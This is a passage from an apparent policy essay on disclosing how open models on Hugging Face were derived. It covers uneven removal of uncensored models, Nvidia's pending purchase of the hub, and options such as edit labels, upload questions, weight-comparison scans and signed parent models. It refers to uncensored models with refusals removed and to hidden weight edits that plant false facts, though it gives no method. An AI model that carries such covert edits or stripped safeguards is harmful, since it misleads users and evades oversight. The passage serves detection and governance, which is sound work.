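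Enforcement looks uneven from outside. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could be used for cyber attacks* (November 2026), the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker drew attention to models that remain available. The Triangle104 account is gone, but 10a Labs doesn't record the same for mradermacher, which had published three times as many copies of uncensored models. Its study doesn't say why Triangle104 disappeared, and the owner may have deleted the account.

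Some unevenness in moderation is hard to avoid, because a model that answers questions about hacking can help an attacker or a security tester. Edit labels would help moderators find the remaining copies of a removed model, but moderators would still have to decide which models to remove.

Nvidia has agreed to buy the hub Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, as Huang (2026) announced on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The deal has not closed. As of 4 December, the companies were aiming to close in the first half of 2027 and still needed regulatory clearance, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

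Huang has promised that the hub will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips. The announcement mentions improvements to safety and model evaluation but includes no commitment on lineage or edits. Nvidia has the money to run large-scale checks and already signs the models in its own catalogue. Nvidia also says it is the largest contributor of open models to Hugging Face, with more than 500. It would therefore have to decide whether its own models, as well as its competitors', had broken any rule on disclosing parent models, so an outside body would be better placed to hear disputes.

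### Options for disclosure

Lawmakers and hubs could add no new duty. A dishonest editor would ignore a new rule, so the extra work would fall on honest publishers, including people who publish models as a hobby. Many publishers are small. Of the producers of uncensored models that 10a Labs counted, 61% had released only one. Nobody has shown that hidden knowledge edits are common, but nobody has had a good way to look for them, so the lack of evidence does not show that they are rare. Doing nothing also leaves honest publishers with no accurate option to choose on Hugging Face.

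A voluntary label would fix that last problem with very little work. Hugging Face could add "direct edit" to its four relations between a model and its parent, and editing software could fill it in. A change to Heretic alone would label a large share of new uncensored models. Someone who plants a false fact would leave the label off, and honest publishers might stop using it too if it led to automatic removal. Automatic removal would also hurt researchers who rely on public copies.

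Hugging Face could go further and require uploaders to answer a question before it publishes a derivative, such as whether they changed any weights other than by training, merging or rounding. The question should cover only the uploader's own work, because F's publisher can't vouch for E. The main benefit is that a dishonest publisher would have to make a false statement instead of leaving a field blank, which would give the hub a clear reason to remove the model if the edit came to light.

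But the hub could rarely check the answer, and users might trust a false "no" more than a blank field. Answering would also be a lot of work for people who upload many models, such as researchers who publish a checkpoint from every stage of an experiment, though software could fill in the field for most of them. The hub could also exempt models with few downloads. Erfan and colleagues found about 98,000 models with more than 100 downloads, roughly 3% of the hub's current total. The exemption would spare most hobbyists, but it could also cover E if hardly anyone downloaded it before F became popular.

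Automatic scans at upload are the only option here that doesn't depend on the publisher's cooperation. A hub already stores many of the parent models, so it could compare weights without downloading anything. The main objection is the error rate. The two-signal audit for missing refusals has an 11% false-positive rate, so if about 200 new Qwen derivatives were uploaded a day and all were harmless, it would falsely flag about 20 a day in this family alone. A student might just delete a flagged model, while a company could assign someone to contest the flag. The audit would also probably miss E's edit. If a hub does scan, it would do less harm by privately sending the uploader the result and a question than by putting a warning on the model's page.

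The last option is to require signatures only from the developers of prominent original models. These developers have staff who can do it, hobbyists would have no new work, and investigators would get a trusted reference for the models that most derivatives come from. Critics could fairly object that a signature on B reveals nothing about E by itself, and that somebody would have to decide which models are prominent. This option also can't help with old models whose developers have disappeared, although a library or research institute could sign copies it has kept since their release.

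Signed parents and a voluntary label seem worth adopting first, because they take little effort and don't involve accusing anyone. A required field makes more sense once editing and training programs can fill it in. The evidence doesn't yet support public warnings based on scans alone. Hugging Face could make all of these changes without a new law, but they would apply only on its own site, and a publisher who objected could move to another.
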